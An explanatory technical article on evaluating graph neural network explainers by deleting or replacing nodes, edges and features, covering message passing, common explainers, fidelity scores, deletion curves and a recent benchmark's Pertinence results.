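# Testing feature attributions in graph neural networks by removing and replacing parts of the graph

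## Graph neural networks, attributions and the claim being tested

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, edges that connect pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other common inputs are citation networks, social networks and maps of interacting proteins. A trained GNN outputs a prediction without a reason for it. An explainer is a method that tries to supply the reason, usually as an attribution, which is a score for how much each node, edge or feature contributed to that one prediction. The highest-ranked part of the graph is the explanation subgraph, and the rest is the complement.

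*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes attributions as a debugging tool. If the scores show that a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data, the developer can correct the data or retrain the model. A developer who relies on incorrect scores, however, will fix the wrong thing. One way to check the scores is to remove or replace the highest-ranked parts of the graph, run the same model again and measure how much its output changes.

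### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitromethane is small enough to work through by hand. Without its hydrogens, it has four atoms: a carbon bonded to a nitrogen, which is bonded to two oxygens. The nitrogen and its two oxygens form a nitro group, written NO₂. Each atom starts with three features, one per element, so carbon is (1, 0, 0), nitrogen is (0, 1, 0) and each oxygen is (0, 0, 1).

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models share one scheme, which they named message passing. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbors, adds the messages together, and uses the total to update its own features:

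$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the current feature vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbors, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as the bond type. Training determines the message function $M$ and the update function $U$.

In the simplest case, each message is a copy of the neighbor's vector, and the update adds the messages to the node's own vector. After one layer the carbon holds (1, 1, 0), the nitrogen (1, 1, 2) and each oxygen (0, 1, 1). The carbon's vector reflects the nitrogen next to it and nothing further away. After a second layer the carbon holds (1, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Its third entry, the one for oxygen, is no longer zero, although the carbon has no bond to an oxygen. Real networks also apply learned weights and nonlinear functions, but information still spreads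 one step per layer.

A prediction about the whole molecule needs one more step, the readout, which combines all the node vectors into one, regardless of their order. For nitromethane, adding the vectors after the second layer gives (6, 10, 12). A final classifier would turn that sum into a prediction, such as the probability that the molecule causes mutations. For a prediction about a single node, such as the topic of one paper in a citation network, the classifier uses that node's vector without a readout.

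Three architectures recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how they weight the messages.

- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbors' vectors with equal weight and passes the result through a small neural network. A sum preserves how many neighbors of each kind a node has, whereas an average keeps only the proportions and a maximum keeps only which kinds occur.
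- The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, multiplies each message by $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ counts a node's neighbors plus the node itself. The nitrogen's message to the carbon in nitromethane gets the weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4}$, about 0.35.
- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes each weight from the features of the two nodes and rescales the weights so that those arriving at any one node sum to 1.

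### The explainers

The attention weights of a GAT could serve as an attribution without further computation, and Veličković and colleagues suggested that analyzing them might help interpretation. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) objected in *GNNExplainer* that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, even though it may be essential to one node's prediction and irrelevant to another's. Most work therefore relies on separate explainers, and five of them appear repeatedly.

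*Saliency* scores a feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) applied saliency to graph networks in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, using the squared gradient.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of the same name in image recognition, to highlight the regions of a picture that matter for a given label. The graph version weights the entries of the node vectors from a late layer by the gradient of the output.

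*Integrated Gradients*, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. For molecules, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used a baseline graph with the same connections as the molecule, but with every atom and bond type set to "unspecified".

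*GNNExplainer* learns a mask for each prediction, with a number between 0 and 1 for every edge and every feature. It searches for a small mask under which the model still gives its original prediction.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces *SubgraphX*, which uses a tree search to find connected subgraphs by pruning nodes step by step. It scores each candidate by an approximate Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Here, that value is the average change in the model's output when the subgraph joins sampled groups of the nodes around it.

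The last two methods already work by altering the graph and observing the output. A removal test measures something close to what they optimize, which gives them an advantage over the gradient methods.

All five are post-hoc explainers, which are separate methods applied to a model after it has been trained. A self-explainable GNN produces its explanation as part of its own computation. For example, *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) presents AMIGA, a network whose score is exactly the sum of the contributions it reports. This removes one source of error, because the contributions don't have to be estimated by a separate method. They still need to be tested, for reasons that depend on what an attribution is claimed to show.

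### What an attribution claims

Suppose an explainer gives a molecule's nitro group a high score and a distant carbon a low one. A tester can use these scores to predict that changing the nitro group will change the model's output a lot, while changing the carbon will hardly affect it. The tester keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the input.

This is an intervention in the causal-inference sense. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) explains interventions with the *do*-operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, to see what follows. In medicine or economics, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, but a tester can run a GNN on both the original graph and the altered one and compare the outputs directly.

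The forecast is stronger than what some explainers guarantee. Saliency measures the effect of tiny changes, and deleting an atom is a large change. A toy problem from Baldassarre and Azizpour shows that a gradient can also seem odd as an explanation. They trained a network to predict how a disease spreads through a group of people, then asked why one healthy person became infected. Saliency placed high relevance on that person's own initial state, because a person who starts out sicker ends up sicker. This correctly describes the network's sensitivity, but most people would have named the infectious neighbor as the cause.

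Scores that add up exactly can mislead as well. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and the baseline for each is 0, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of one half. The scores sum to the output of 1, as they should, but setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, which is twice that input's score. The same caution applies to any additive explanation with terms that depend on several parts of the graph at once. Testers mostly avoid this problem by using only the ranking. They remove the top-ranked parts and do not check whether the size of each score was right.

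### Correlation with the output is not influence on it

MUTAG is a standard dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that carbon rings and NO₂ groups may both lead to mutations, so the dataset is well suited to testing whether an explainer identifies the relevant parts of a molecule.

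Suppose the mutagenic molecules with a nitro group in the training data nearly always contain an aromatic ring too, and a GNN has learned to respond to the nitro group alone. Across a thousand of these molecules, the network's scores will be high where there is a ring and low where there is none, so the ring does predict the model's output. But replacing the ring while keeping the nitro group leaves the score unchanged, whereas replacing the nitro group lowers it, so the ring accompanies the cause of the output but plays no part in producing it.

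Jiang and colleagues warn that explainers' importance scores can overrate parts of this kind. Some explainers never alter the graph. GraphLIME, for example, explains the prediction for one node by fitting a simpler model to the features and predictions of the nodes around it, and such a fit cannot separate two features that always occur together. Grad-CAM can go wrong in a different way, because it scores node vectors from a late layer, when each vector already contains information from elsewhere in the graph. In nitromethane, the carbon's vector had a nonzero oxygen entry after two layers, so a high Grad-CAM score on that carbon could be due entirely to the oxygens. In a larger molecule, ring atoms near a nitro group could get high scores for the same reason. The survey by Yuan and colleagues calls it a heuristic assumption that final node vectors reflect the importance of the input.

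Balanced data can remove part of the ambiguity. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used tasks such as deciding whether a molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, with 1,200 molecules for each combination: both groups, only fluoride, only carbonyl, and neither. A network cannot do well on such a dataset by using one group as a proxy for the other. Experimental data are seldom this balanced, and when they are not, the only way to learn which of two co-occurring groups a model relies on is to change one and keep the other.

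A second GNN trained on the same unbalanced molecules might instead respond to the ring, ignore the nitro group, and still be almost as accurate. An explanation that highlights the ring would describe this network correctly, but a chemist who expected the nitro group would mark it wrong.

### Faithful to the model, plausible to a person

The chemist and the tester are judging different things. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model itself uses. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or have annotated. In the words of Yuan and colleagues, explanations should identify features "important for the model, not our humans". (The word faithfulness has other uses. For Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues it means that an attribution method gets less accurate as the model gets worse, which they tested by damaging the training data on purpose.)

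The additive-model paper shows that plausibility alone settles little. It measured how well several methods recover annotated patterns in two datasets, using AUROC, the chance that a node inside the pattern ranks above a node outside it. Random scores would get 0.5. AMIGA reached 0.99 on the first dataset and 1.00 on the second. Integrated Gradients, applied to a GIN, scored 0.88 and 0.22, so on the second dataset it mostly ranked the annotated nodes below the rest. It may have misdescribed the GIN, or the GIN may have reached its predictions some other way and Integrated Gradients reported that accurately. GNNExplainer, also applied to a GIN, scored 0.72 on the second dataset, so the two explainers give different accounts of what the network uses. Comparison with the annotations cannot show which is right, because the annotations describe the data and not the network. Altering the nodes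 each explainer ranks highest and running the GIN again would give direct evidence.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the lack of ground truth as the deepest difficulty in explaining GNNs, and as the reason faithfulness is so much harder to establish than plausibility. Outside synthetic problems, the correct explanation is rarely known. Interventions partly avoid this difficulty because they can test an attribution without a known correct explanation, as long as the model can run on the altered graph.

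Removal tests reveal effects on the model, which can differ from effects in nature. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network to predict how well organic compounds dissolve in water, and a method that splits the prediction among the atoms gave positive credit to the hydroxyl (OH) groups of sucrose. This explanation is plausible because chemists know that such groups are associated with solubility. If deleting them lowered the predicted solubility, that would be some evidence that the explanation is also faithful to the model. Neither finding would show that hydroxyl groups make sugar dissolve, which chemists established by other means. An attribution could pass the test whether the network had that dependence right, exaggerated or backwards. Similarly, a removal test that singles out the nitro group in a mutagenicity model shows a chemist where the model's prediction comes from, but not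 what the compound does to a bacterium.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A tester can intervene on either the explanation subgraph or the rest of the graph. The subgraph is necessary if the prediction changes when it is removed, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only the subgraph is kept. A subgraph can have one property without the other. If a model predicts "mutagenic" only when a molecule has both a nitro group and a ring, the nitro group alone is necessary but not sufficient. If either one is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic", then in a molecule that has both, the nitro group is sufficient but not necessary.

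*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful only when it is both sufficient and necessary. It measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the degrees of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero whenever either is zero. It proves that on some tasks a natural kind of explanation, the smallest subgraph that distinguishes the class, scores exactly zero. Such a subgraph can correctly identify what marks a molecule as belonging to a class but still leave out most of what would affect the model's prediction, and a faithful explanation has to include every cause of that prediction. A low score on one of these tests therefore does not always mean that the explainer picked irrelevant parts.

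Both definitions also depend on the words "taken away" and "kept", which are less clear for a graph than for a picture. Baldassarre and Azizpour pointed out that graying out one pixel barely affects what an image shows, while replacing one atom or bond can turn a molecule into a different compound or into something that isn't a molecule. The network will still return a number for the altered graph, even if nothing in the training data resembles it.

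## Running the basic removal test

The basic test measures how much a model's output changes when a tester removes the parts of the graph that an explainer ranked highest. It compares this with the change when the tester instead removes the same number of parts at random.

1. Run the GNN on the intact graph. Write down the class it predicts, which is the target class from here on, and the probability it gives that class.
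2. Run the explainer for the target class and rank the nodes, edges or features by score.
3. Choose a removal budget, meaning how many of the top-ranked parts to take out.
4. Remove those parts and run the same GNN again, with its weights unchanged.
5. Record the new probability of the target class, and whether the predicted class changed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times with the same number of randomly chosen parts, and average the results.
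7. Run the reverse test. Keep only the top-ranked parts, remove the complement and record the output, then do the same with random parts.

What it means to remove a node or an edge is a choice in itself. For now, suppose that the tester simply deletes it.

The target class has to stay fixed because the model's top class may change after the removal. Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.92 of being mutagenic, and 0.35 after the removal. Its top class is now "not mutagenic", at 0.65. Comparing the two top probabilities gives a drop of 0.27, but the probability of "mutagenic" dropped by 0.57. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this error by defining fidelity as the drop in confidence in the class the model originally predicted.

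*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compares three common ways to set the budget. A threshold keeps every edge with a score above some value, but one explainer may give most edges a high score while another gives even its best edges less than 0.5. A sparsity level fixes the share of the graph to leave out of the explanation, so larger graphs get larger explanations. Top-k keeps the same number of edges every time. Amara and colleagues chose top-k, with 10 edges for their main results, and also tried budgets from 1 to 100. Under any of these rules, all the explainers in a comparison need the same budget, because removing more of a graph tends to change the output more.

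Many explainers give each edge a weight between 0 and 1. A tester can multiply the edges by these weights (a soft mask) or first round the weights to 0 or 1 (a hard mask). Only a hard mask removes edges completely. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports scores for both, with a cutoff of 0.5 for the hard mask.

If the prediction concerns a single node, the tester must avoid deleting that node. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) omits the removal score for node classification because the remaining graph might not contain the node being classified. Removing edges avoids the problem, since the node stays even if it loses all its connections.

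### Fid+ and Fid−

*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) used "fidelity" to mean how much an explanation matters to the classification, and measured it by hiding parts of the input. The survey by Yuan and colleagues set out the two scores now in common use, one for removing the explanation subgraph and one for keeping only that subgraph.

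Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $S_i$ its explanation subgraph and $G_i \setminus S_i$ the complement. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the class that the model predicts for the intact graph, and $f(\cdot)_{\hat{y}_i}$ the probability it gives that class. The probability versions are

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{\hat{y}_i}\right]$$

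$$\text{Fid}^{-}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i} - f(S_i)_{\hat{y}_i}\right]$$

A high Fid+ is evidence of necessity, and a Fid− near zero is evidence of sufficiency. The accuracy versions ignore the probabilities and count how often the predicted class changes. With $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ for the class that the model predicts for an altered graph, and $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, they are

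$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat{y}_i\right)$$

$$\text{Fid}^{-}_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}(S_i) = \hat{y}_i\right)$$

These accuracy formulas come from Amara and colleagues, who distinguish explaining the model from explaining the phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, the tester replaces the predicted class with the true label and checks whether removal turns right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse. The choice matters whenever the model makes a mistake. Suppose it classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic, and removing the nitro group corrects the prediction. The nitro group influenced the model, and the formula above counts the removal as a success. A signed difference in accuracy would count it as −1, because the model became more accurate. The predicted class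 is the right reference for a claim about what the model uses.

Amara and colleagues also found that explainers generally scored lower on wrong predictions than on right ones. An average over both depends partly on the model's accuracy, so it's better to report the two scores separately.

Another problem is that the probability version can be negative. At one setting in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, SubgraphX had a Fid− of −0.11 on a dataset of tweets turned into graphs, meaning that the model was more confident on the selected subgraphs alone than on the full graphs. Sufficiency means that the prediction stays the same, so this score should not count as better than zero just because it is lower. Signed changes can also cancel, so a rise of 0.3 on one graph and a fall of 0.3 on another average to zero. Amara and colleagues solve both problems for Fid− by taking the absolute value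 of each change when the aim is to explain the model. For Fid+ the sign is worth keeping, because if removing a part raises the target class's probability, that part was evidence against the prediction.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A GNN predicts with probability 0.92 that a molecule is mutagenic, and an explainer ranks the molecule's atoms by importance. The tester decides to remove three atoms.

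| Input to the model | Probability of "mutagenic" | Change from the intact graph |
|---|---|---|
| Intact molecule | 0.92 | |
| Without the top three nodes | 0.35 | Fid+ = 0.57 |
| Without three random nodes, on average | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Only the top three nodes | 0.70 | Fid− = 0.22 |

Removing three random atoms lowers the prediction by about 0.12, so 0.45 of the 0.57 drop depends on which three atoms are removed. The reverse test also needs a comparison with chance. If three random atoms alone gave a probability of 0.40, the chance Fid− would be 0.52, and the explainer's 0.22 would be a clear improvement.

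The accuracy version is much cruder. With two classes and a cutoff of 0.5, removing the top three nodes changes the predicted class and keeping only those nodes doesn't, so the explanation gets perfect scores, a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0. If the removal had left the probability at 0.51, Fid+ would have been 0. Averaging over many graphs reduces the effect of these jumps, but the probability version remains more sensitive. The accuracy version is simpler to interpret because it measures how often the predicted class changes.

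### Combining the two tests

Amara and colleagues proposed the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}^-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ sum to 1. In the invented example, equal weights give 2 × 0.57 × 0.78 / (0.57 + 0.78), or about 0.66. For the random nodes, the same formula gives 2 × 0.12 × 0.48 / (0.12 + 0.48), or about 0.19. Because the mean is harmonic, a high score on one test can't make up for a failing score on the other. The formula assumes that both parts lie between 0 and 1, but signed scores can fall outside that range.

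Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, took two similar measures from causal inference. Their probability of necessity (PN) is the share of graphs for which removing the explanation subgraph changes the predicted class. Their probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share for which the subgraph alone preserves it. They combine the two as

$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

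PN is the same as the accuracy version of Fid+, PS is 1 − Fid−, and $F_{NS}$ equals the characterization score with equal weights. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* uses the same harmonic mean and calls it f1-fidelity.

Tan and colleagues' results show why a tester needs to measure both PN and PS. On a filtered set of mutagenicity data, CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, had a PN of 96% and a PS of 7%, for a combined score of 14%. GNNExplainer had a PN of 72% and a PS of 97%, for a combined score of 83%. Their own method, CF², optimizes for both properties and had a combined score of 99%. Subgraph size may explain part of the gap in PS, because CF-GNNExplainer's subgraphs averaged about 8 edges and the other two methods' averaged about 15.

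On an artificial dataset called Tree-Cycles, all four explainers in the study had a PN of 100%, so the removal test couldn't distinguish between them. Without a random control, it's also unclear whether removing any few edges would have had the same effect. The results list a combined score of 72.79% for GNNExplainer's explanations of node features on the CiteSeer citation network, but its PN of 71.64% and PS of 99.50% combine to 83.3%. The corrected score is almost level with CF²'s 83.60%, so it's worth recomputing combined scores from their parts.

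Tan and colleagues also tested $F_{NS}$ on three datasets where they knew which part of each graph determined its label. Ranking the explainers by $F_{NS}$ gave the same order as ranking them by how well they recovered that part. This is encouraging, but the test involved only four explainers and models that were about 98% accurate.

Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*, subtract Fid− from Fid+ instead. The intact graph's output then cancels:

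$$\text{Fid}^+ - \text{Fid}^- = f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

The result is the output for the explanation subgraph minus the output for the complement. In the example, it is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Subtraction is simple and works with negative scores, but it lets a strong result on one test offset a weak result on the other.

In the software library PyTorch Geometric, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* implements the accuracy versions of these formulas and the characterization score. It returns an error for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Another function there, for the area under a "fidelity curve", can be misleading. It divides Fid+ by 1 − Fid− at each point, so the result goes up when an explanation becomes less sufficient. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.57/0.78, or 0.73. If the top three nodes alone gave a probability of only 0.40,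 the explanation would be worse but the ratio would rise to 0.57/0.48, or 1.19.

### How well chance does

Whether a Fid+ of 0.5 is good depends on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues included random selection in their experiments, so each method's score can be compared with it. The figures below are probability versions at a sparsity of 0.7, where the explanation contains about 30% of the graph. BBBP is a dataset of molecules, BA-2Motifs consists of artificial graphs with one of two shapes attached, and Graph-SST2 turns sentences into graphs of words. PGExplainer trains a single network to select edges in all graphs.

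| Method | BBBP, Fid+ / Fid− | BA-2Motifs, Fid+ / Fid− | Graph-SST2, Fid+ / Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.27 |
| SubgraphX | 0.45 / −0.02 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.32 / −0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| PGExplainer | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.09 |

GNNExplainer's Fid+ of 0.50 on BA-2Motifs is almost the same as random selection's, because removing 30% of one of these graphs usually disrupts the model's prediction, whichever parts are removed. PGExplainer scores far below random selection on the removal test for that dataset but has the best Fid− of the four. Its subgraphs are nearly enough for the prediction, yet removing them has little effect, as would happen if the rest of the graph contained a second copy of the same evidence.

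GNNExplainer shows a milder version of this pattern. On all five graph-classification datasets in the survey, its Fid+ was within 0.02 of chance, while its Fid− was better than chance by about 0.05 to 0.10 on four of them. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that optimizes only for sufficiency.

Random selections should resemble the explainer's selection in structure as well as size. Three scattered atoms usually have more bonds to the rest of a molecule than three adjacent ones, so deleting them does more damage to the structure. If an explainer always returns a connected subgraph, random connected subgraphs are a fairer control.

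### Deletion curves

Fid+ uses a single budget, so it doesn't depend on how the parts within that budget are ordered, and a different explainer might score higher with another budget. A deletion curve avoids both problems by removing the parts one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and recording the output after each removal. If $C(k)$ is the target class's probability after $k$ removals, then $C(0)$ is the original probability and $C(0) - C(k)$ is the Fid+ for a budget of $k$ on that graph.

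The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Dividing by the number of steps $K$ gives an average height:

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C(k-1) + C(k)}{2}$$

A smaller area is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall early. If the probability in the invented example falls from 0.92 to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.35 as the top three nodes are removed, the area is about 0.63. If random removals give 0.92, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.80 on average, the area is about 0.87. Reversing the order of the top three nodes would change the area but leave Fid+ at 0.57. Areas are comparable only between curves that start from the same output and run for the same number of steps.

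### A benchmark against random orderings

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) used deletion curves to compare eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about 2 million explanations. Each of the five datasets had a node-level and an edge-level task. The classification datasets were the Cora citation network, a network of GitHub developers, and artificial graphs with house-shaped patterns. The regression datasets were a network of movies and a fully artificial graph. For each task, the researchers trained two-layer GCNs and GATs and explained the same 100 predictions with every explainer.

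Edges and features are tested separately. For the edge test, all edges that can affect a prediction are sorted by score and deleted one by one, highest first, until the predicted class changes or, for regression, until the output crosses a threshold.

To test features, the procedure replaces their values with values from a reference graph instead of deleting them. The reference graph centers on a medoid, the member of a group closest to the others. If the model assigns a Cora paper to one topic, the references are typical papers from the other topics. The procedure copies feature values from the reference into the original, most important first, until the prediction changes. The ranking lists the target node's features and its neighbors' features as separate entries. When the procedure replaces a neighbor feature, it does so in all the neighbors at once, taking the values from reference neighbors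 paired with them at random.

Effective Compactness is the number of changes needed, up to a limit of 100, and lower is better. For features, it is the smallest number over all the references. Nerini and colleagues chose the limit because nobody can usefully inspect an explanation with more than 100 parts. The score can be misleading on small graphs. If only eight edges can affect a prediction and deleting all eight never changes it, the score is 8, which wrongly suggests a compact explanation. A tester should also report how often the prediction changed.

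Pertinence compares the explainer's ordering with random ones. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's deletion curve is strictly below a random curve, averaged over $N$ random orderings:

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left(C_{\text{del}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}^{(j)}(k)\right)$$

Here $K$ is the explanation's Effective Compactness, so the comparison stops once the explainer's own ordering has changed the prediction or reached the limit. For features, the score is also averaged over the references. Pertinence counts the steps at which the ordering beats chance but ignores the margin. An ordering that beats chance by 0.001 at every step scores 1.00, the same as one that beats it by 0.5, so Pertinence complements Fid+ but doesn't replace it.

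The table gives Pertinence first for features, then for edges. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. GraphMask learns which edges carry messages the network doesn't need.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.97 |
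| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.38 |

Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients score nearly the same throughout, but Input×Gradient is faster. It takes at most about 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with up to 1.3 seconds for Integrated Gradients, so Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default. The Effective Compactness results also support this choice. In node classification, Input×Gradient needed an average of 25 feature substitutions or 38 edge deletions to change a prediction, compared with 32 or 43 for GNNExplainer and 83 or 61 for GraphMask. GNNExplainer and GraphMask also gave somewhat different scores when run twice on the same input, while the other six explainers were fully repeatable.

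GNNExplainer ranked features well in classification, but its edge rankings were close to chance in three of the four kinds of task. Nerini and colleagues say gradient methods do better because they have direct access to the model's weights, while GNNExplainer and GraphMask use random perturbations. That can't be the full explanation, because GNNExplainer also trains its mask by following gradients through the model. The benchmark also lacks a keep-only test, the test closest to what GNNExplainer optimizes.

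Other comparisons ranked different explainers first. SubgraphX did best in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, but the 2026 benchmark excluded it and PGExplainer because it was limited to explainers that have an open-source license, score both edges and features, and can handle all four kinds of task. Amara and colleagues included SubgraphX and Integrated Gradients in their comparison, and Saliency came first on their ten public real-world datasets, though its edge Pertinence in the 2026 benchmark was only 0.57 to 0.68. On a graph of eBay transactions, where the task was to explain correctly detected fraud, Amara and colleagues found that GNNExplainer was the best by a wide margin. A published ranking is a reason to try an explainer, but the test still has to be run on the model in question.

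### Scores below one half

GraphMask had a Pertinence below 0.5 in five of eight cases. A score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random, even though 0.5 looks like the score for chance. Nerini and colleagues give two reasons for this.

Ties lower an explainer's Pertinence, because the formula counts a step as a win only if the explainer's curve is strictly lower. Ties are common when there are few features to choose from, or when many of them matter equally. Suppose the curves coincide at 40% of the steps and the explainer wins two thirds of the rest. Its Pertinence is 0.40. A random ordering with the same number of ties would on average win half of the rest and score 0.30, so the explainer did better than chance. In general, if a share $t$ of the steps are ties, a random ordering would score $(1 - t)/2$ on average.

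The other is a poor reference graph. Suppose the papers on one topic fall into two dissimilar groups. The medoid belongs to one of them, and a paper whose nearest alternative is in the other group receives values that push it in an unhelpful direction. The prediction then changes erratically, and random substitutions can do nearly as much damage as the explainer's. This affects only the feature scores, because the edge test uses no references, so GraphMask's low edge scores must come from ties or bad rankings. Bad rankings are more likely, because its edge deletions also took longer to change predictions than any other explainer's in all four kinds of task.

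The practical guidelines in the same work are stricter. They recommend rejecting any explanation with a Pertinence below 0.5 and aiming for at least 0.6, but acknowledge that some tasks legitimately produce lower values. Applied mechanically, the rule would reject the explainer that scored 0.40 above. Counting each tie as half a win would return the chance level to 0.5. Nerini and colleagues leave such a correction to future work. Until then, a tester can report the share of ties next to the score.

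### How many graphs and how many random orderings

Nerini and colleagues advise testing 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment, and 200 to 500 before relying on an explainer in production. If that is impractical, they suggest drawing the sample evenly across classes and levels of confidence to include both clear and borderline predictions. They also warn that Pertinence and Effective Compactness scores from a benchmark may not carry over to new data because, for example, the number of edge deletions needed depends on how many connections the nodes have.

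When the accuracy version of Fid+ is near 0.5, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.14 with 50 independent predictions, ±0.10 with 100, ±0.07 with 200 and ±0.04 with 500. A hundred graphs are enough to separate a Fid+ of 0.57 from a chance level of 0.12, but not to rank two explainers that score 0.57 and 0.52. Testing both explainers on the same graphs and analyzing the difference graph by graph narrows the margin. Amara and colleagues used 100 nodes per dataset and averaged over five random seeds.

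The random orderings need their own sample size. Nerini and colleagues draw between 30 and 100 for each prediction. After 30, they stop as soon as the average is clearly different from 0.5 or its standard error is below about 0.026. This cut the typical number to between 35 and 40. Each ordering can require up to 100 runs of the model, so stopping early avoids considerable computation. The rule works better for deciding which side of 0.5 a score falls on than for measuring the score exactly, and ties make 0.5 the wrong dividing line. Extra orderings also can't make up for too few graphs, because they reduce only the noise in each prediction's score, not the differences between predictions.

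## Choosing what removing a node or an edge means

The basic test deletes the top-ranked nodes or edges, but much of the software for testing explanations does something else that is also called removal. Four interventions are common, and each leaves the model with different information.

| Intervention | What the model still receives |
|---|---|
| Deleting an edge | Every node and its features, in a graph with one connection fewer. Degrees and attention weights adjust to the new graph. |
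| Silencing an edge's message | The whole graph, except for what that message contained. Degrees and attention weights still count the edge. |
| Deleting a node | A smaller graph, without the node, its features or its edges |
| Zeroing a node's features | Every node and every connection, with zeros in place of that node's features |

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 0 and 3 from its three neighbors, which gives 3. Deleting the edge that carries the 6 leaves two messages, which average 1.5. Silencing that edge replaces the 6 with a 0, but the node still divides by three, which gives 1.

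| Edge removed | Average after deletion | Average after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Carries 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Carries 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Carries 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two interventions give different answers about which edges matter. Deleting the edge that carries the 0 raises the average by 1.5, as large a change as deleting the edge that carries the 6, while silencing it changes nothing. Silencing the edge that carries the 3 lowers the average to 2, but deleting it has no effect because the other two messages also average 3. Both results are valid, because a network that averages responds to the number of neighbors as well as to their messages, and only deletion changes that number.

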